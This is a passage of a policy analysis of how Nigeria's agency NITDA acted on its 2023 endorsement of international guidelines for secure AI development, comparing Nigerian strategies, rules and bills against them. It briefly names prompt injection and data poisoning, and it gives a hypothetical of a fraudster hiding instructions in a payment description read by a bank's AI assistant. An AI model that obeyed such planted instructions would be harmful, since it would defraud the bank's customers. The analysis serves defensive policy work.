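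The document's references include work by public bodies in Germany, Australia, Singapore and Japan, all countries with agencies on the list, but nothing from Nigeria. This is only weak evidence against a Nigerian contribution, since an agency can improve a draft without having its publications cited. NITDA most likely reviewed the text and approved the use of its name, perhaps with some comments.

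## What changed in Nigeria after the endorsement

It is reasonable to credit the Guidelines with a Nigerian measure if it cites them or borrows their wording, or if officials referred to them when explaining it. Britain's code of practice clearly meets this standard, because the government openly based it on the Guidelines. Similar content is weaker evidence, because much of the advice also appears in older guidance on secure software. Timing is weak evidence too, since governments around the world were writing AI rules in these years. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports 3,305 regulatory developments on AI worldwide between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and July 2026, compared with 257 in the almost three years before it.

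### The National AI Strategy

Nigeria's communications ministry (FMCIDE) held a four-day workshop for more than 120 people in April 2024 to prepare a national AI strategy, and released a draft that August. In its introduction, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) presents the endorsement, alongside the Bletchley Declaration, as proof that Nigeria's work on AI extends beyond its borders. It states that Nigeria "joined 18 different countries that adopted the US-led coalition" to make AI secure by design.

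Most of that description is wrong. Britain led the work, Nigeria was one of the 18 countries rather than a nineteenth, and the agencies published advice together without forming a coalition. The drafters cite "Data Dive", a newsletter from the Nigerian data journalism organisation Dataphyte, without identifying the issue. They also cite it for a passage on data protection that dates Nigeria's new law to 2024 and then calls it the 2023 Act. They never give the Guidelines' title, and were probably working from a news summary rather than the Guidelines themselves.

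The passage shows that the ministry thought the endorsement worth mentioning, but the document presents it as a diplomatic achievement and bases no policy on it.

The draft calls for cyber security measures specific to AI and for a national framework for managing safety and security risks. For the details, however, it draws on sources other than the 2023 Guidelines. Its chapter on risk recommends the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023 and which lists security among the features of a trustworthy system.

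The draft recommends keeping old copies of datasets so that developers can rebuild earlier versions of a system, which closely resembles the Guidelines' advice to track versions. But the source for that section is an April 2023 article by the accountancy body ACCA, published seven months before the Guidelines, so the resemblance is not evidence that the advice came from them.

The ministry probably kept the sentence about the endorsement in the final strategy of September 2025, though this is unconfirmed. Buza and Taha report that the final text cites the Bletchley Declaration, which the draft mentions in the sentence before the one about the endorsement. The source numbers in the published version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, also appear to match the draft's, so the ministry probably didn't remove any of the early sources. But the newsletter cited for the endorsement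 also supports the passage on data protection, so it could have stayed on the list even if the ministry had cut the endorsement sentence.

The published strategy names 151 contributors, mostly from universities, technology companies and public bodies. Three are from NITDA, and none are from the Office of the National Security Adviser, which coordinates Nigeria's cyber security. The people most likely to know guidance like the 2023 Guidelines therefore had little part in the strategy.

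### Missing from a 2026 survey

Buza and Taha's survey is the fullest recent account of Nigeria's AI commitments. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, produced it with the group AI Safety Nigeria. The survey lists the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, two texts from the Paris summit, several African Union initiatives and a series of agreements with individual countries, but it does not mention the Guidelines.

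It is more likely that the researchers didn't come across NITDA's endorsement, or didn't think it important enough to list, than that they counted only commitments by governments and left out technical advice endorsed by agencies. They included a statement on AI-generated images endorsed by 61 authorities, including Nigeria's data protection regulator. That was also an agency endorsing a text written with its foreign counterparts, so the researchers had no general rule against including such endorsements.

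The omission is therefore fairly good evidence that the endorsement had a low profile in Nigeria by 2026, but much weaker evidence that it had little influence. NITDA's staff could have used the Guidelines as a checklist when reviewing a government project, and a survey of published laws and policies would not have covered that.

### NITDA's rules and warnings

In February 2025 NITDA issued rules for clearing government IT projects. Federal institutions need its approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more, according to Buza and Taha. This lets NITDA ask about security before the government buys a system, though cheaper systems don't need approval. The Guidelines don't propose official approval of purchases, and NITDA's role in clearing government IT procurement is enough to explain the rules.

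A month later NITDA released a plan for using AI in its own work. Its targets were to halve the time spent processing documents and to have 80% of staff using AI tools within 18 months. Both concern faster work or wider use of AI, which suggests that adoption was a more pressing goal than security.

The best opportunity to use the Guidelines came in 2026, when NITDA issued its *National Software Development Guideline*. Inuwa, the agency's director general, signed it on 14 July, and the agency posted it in August. It sets minimum requirements for software used in Nigeria, and it defines software to include AI systems and algorithmic decision-making tools. The table compares it with the 2023 Guidelines.

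| Subject | The Guidelines (2023) | NITDA's software guideline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out likely attacks and limit what the AI can do | Consider security when designing the system |
| Testing | Evaluate security before release, including by red teaming | Test security before release and keep reports of simulated attacks |
| Logs | Log inputs and monitor the system's behaviour | Log all user actions and system events, and protect the logs from tampering |
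| Attacks on machine learning | Guard against prompt injection, data poisoning and the copying of models | Add unspecified "additional safeguards" for AI |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory once in effect |

Both documents cover design, testing and logs, as any guide to secure software would. They differ on attacks specific to machine learning. NITDA deals with AI in a single sentence, which also applies to cloud software and distributed systems, and leaves developers to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

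For detailed security requirements, NITDA relies on OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on securing software. Developers must protect against the "OWASP Top 10", a list of common weaknesses, and comply with OWASP's standard for checking an application's security. NITDA doesn't name OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models, which includes prompt injection. It also doesn't cite the Guidelines or borrow any distinctive wording from them.

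The hypothetical bank with the AI customer assistant would have to follow NITDA's guideline, which covers software for the financial sector. It would need to test the assistant and keep detailed logs. But its developers could work through every specific requirement without considering that a fraudster might hide instructions in a payment description.

NITDA's guideline is also more enforceable than the Guidelines. Government software must comply to pass project clearance, and NITDA can audit systems and restrict government use of those that fall short. For private companies, the guideline mentions only review and remediation, although the NITDA Act makes it an offence to ignore the agency's guidelines. As far as is known, the guideline is not yet in force. It takes effect on a date set by NITDA, which does not appear to have announced one.

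In October 2026 NITDA warned about the risks of putting confidential data into public AI tools. The Guidelines give similar advice on sensitive data that users send to an outside model, but recommend that the provider build in the controls. A public warning leaves more of the responsibility with users, which the secure by design principle was meant to change. NITDA also called for minimum cyber security standards that month. That call is closer to the spirit of the Guidelines, but an IT regulator could easily have made it without them.

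### Similar duties from other regulators

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which did not endorse the Guidelines, issued the binding rules that most resemble them. Its General Application and Implementation Directive took effect in September 2025. According to Buza and Taha, it requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to build safeguards into the design, test the system in a low-risk setting, monitor it after launch and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough. Organisations must also assess the impact on people's data before high-risk processing, such as automated decision-making.

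This sequence runs from design to operation, as the Guidelines do, and both build protection in from the start. That similarity is not evidence that the commission took the idea from the British text. The directive implements a law that the president signed five months before the Guidelines came out, and data protection has its own long-standing principle of "privacy by design", a phrase the commission used in the title of a guide for AI innovators in November 2025.

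The directive also matters more to companies for now because it is in force. Mondaq's *Beyond future AI laws* calls it "commercially and legally risky" to assume that AI is largely unregulated in Nigeria until the country passes an AI law. But the directive, like the Act behind it, covers only personal data.

The Central Bank of Nigeria's June 2025 standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems require an independent check of AI models every year, covering accuracy, bias and any decline in performance. The Guidelines don't set a timetable for such checks. A Nigerian bank's most precise duties on AI may therefore come from its own regulator and be unrelated to NITDA's endorsement.

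### The digital economy bill

The *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025*, which is before the National Assembly, would give NITDA much stronger powers and make it the regulator of AI. Anyone who develops, deploys or uses an AI system would have to ensure it is "safe, secure, and robust". Developers and operators would also have to manage risks, keep auditable records and follow good information security practices. These duties would vary with the system's risk and the organisation's means, which should help small start-ups.

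The bill would let NITDA inspect companies, accredit independent auditors and suspend systems that pose serious risks. NITDA could also impose a penalty of up to ₦10 million or 2% of a company's annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. Courts could order developers and operators to pay damages for harm their systems cause. The bill would apply to foreign providers whose systems people use in Nigeria, and 2% of Nigerian revenue could be a substantial sum for a large foreign model company.

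The chapters on AI and cyber security do not mention the Guidelines, and the bill's definition of AI seems to come from another source. Unlike the Guidelines, the bill covers systems based on logic and on knowledge that people have written down, so a bank's hand-written rule for refusing loans might count as AI.

Nigeria could evidently have arrived at a security requirement without endorsing the Guidelines. No Kenyan agency endorsed them, yet Buza and Taha report that a bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in February 2026 would require safeguards for the robustness, accuracy and cyber security of AI systems.

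Supporters of the Nigerian bill have repeatedly said it was about to pass. An earlier version had its first reading in July 2024. Adesanya's *Bill on e-Governance, Digital Economy Scales Second Reading at Senate* reports that the 2025 version had its first reading on 3 July 2025 and later passed its second in the Senate. In November 2025, the chairmen of the responsible committees promised that both chambers would pass it within the week, and allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025) reported that the president would probably sign it that week.

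In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* (2026) described progress on the National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill as slow and reported that it had got no further than its first reading in the House of Representatives. The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act* reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, said in June that it was in its third reading and would be ready for the president's assent in "the next few weeks or months". The headline of THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) repeated the forecast on 9 July. Nothing since then confirms that the bill has become law.

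### The case that the endorsement helped

Nigerian officials have a serious argument for joining international efforts of this kind. The AI strategy called for Nigeria to set high standards for responsible AI and help shape international work on the technology. It also argued that communities in poorer countries should decide for themselves how much risk to accept. If those countries stay away, others will write the rules for them. Inuwa has continued to take part in such work. In April 2026 he represented the minister at a workshop in Abuja on international technology standards, according to TechEconomy's *Digital economy bill will deepen AI, cloud adoption* (2026).

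This is an argument for taking part in global rule-making generally, but the Guidelines are a poor example because NITDA probably had little say over the text.

The endorsement may still have improved Nigeria's standing with foreign governments. In a joint statement in July 2024, Nigeria and the US Department of Commerce raised the possibility of exchanges between the US AI Safety Institute and Nigeria's AI centre on safe and secure AI, according to the news site iWitness. *Nigeria, US strengthen collaboration on data governance* (Olomu, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Inuwa announced closer cooperation with the United States on AI, cyber security and data privacy. NITDA may have seemed a more natural partner because it had already endorsed American and British advice. But Nigeria is also Africa's most populous country and had attended the Bletchley summit, and either fact could explain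 the interest.

NITDA was absent from the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. This is only weak evidence that it had not gained lasting standing, because 16 of the other agencies behind the 2023 Guidelines were absent too.

More practically, the endorsement gives NITDA a ready-made text to draw on. Its software guideline requires additional safeguards for AI without specifying them, and the digital economy bill refers to good practices of information security without defining them. The Guidelines' 17 recommendations could fill both gaps, and NITDA could easily explain using them because it has already endorsed them.

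### The case that it changed little

Critics say that Nigeria writes AI policies more readily than it carries them out. Their criticism is of AI policy in general, but it applies well to voluntary advice such as the Guidelines. The University of Sydney's *Africa needs to achieve AI sovereignty for economic development* (2026), which focuses on Nigeria, concludes that developing policies is not enough and suggests consequences for organisations that ignore ethical guidelines. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* asks how much protection people get in practice from their existing legal right to challenge automated decisions. If a right in an Act of parliament is hard to use, unenforced advice is unlikely to protect people better.

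*Making AI Accountable* (2026), by the Nigerian law firm SSKOHN, raises a similar question about the national strategy. It credits the strategy with correctly identifying security threats and other risks, then examines how far the strategy's concern for data protection turns into legal obligations. One of the strategy's 151 contributors worked at the firm.

The sharpest criticism on security came a year earlier, when an expert named Obadare said that Nigeria was "rushing ahead without embedding security and governance into the architecture", according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria's AI ambitions face risk without governance and security, say experts* (2025). The Guidelines make almost exactly the same argument, and NITDA had endorsed them 18 months before he spoke. Obadare recommended two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. His complaint suggests that building in security was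 not yet common practice, and his choice of standards is consistent with the Guidelines' low profile.

Critics also point to a lack of staff and money, and the government's own documents support them. The implementation chapter of the August 2024 draft had four headings, including one for funding, with no text under any of them. FMCIDE rated shortages of money and skilled workers as high risks to the strategy. It also quoted an estimate by the president of the Nigeria Computer Society that only 3% of the country's IT professionals focus on AI and robotics. Only a small fraction of those would be able to test a model for poisoned data.

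Training has expanded since the endorsement. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) reports that training in AI and other digital skills has reached more than 700,000 Nigerians, including 2,000 civil servants. The data protection regulator also received specialised training in AI governance. These programmes should eventually give Nigeria more people who could apply the Guidelines, although general AI skills are not the same as the ability to defend a system from attack.

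The critics' reading fits the evidence better, but a lack of legal power doesn't explain why NITDA hasn't turned the advice it endorsed into Nigerian rules. NITDA issued its software guideline under the Act of 2007, without waiting for the new bill, and it could have used the same powers for this advice at any time since November 2023.
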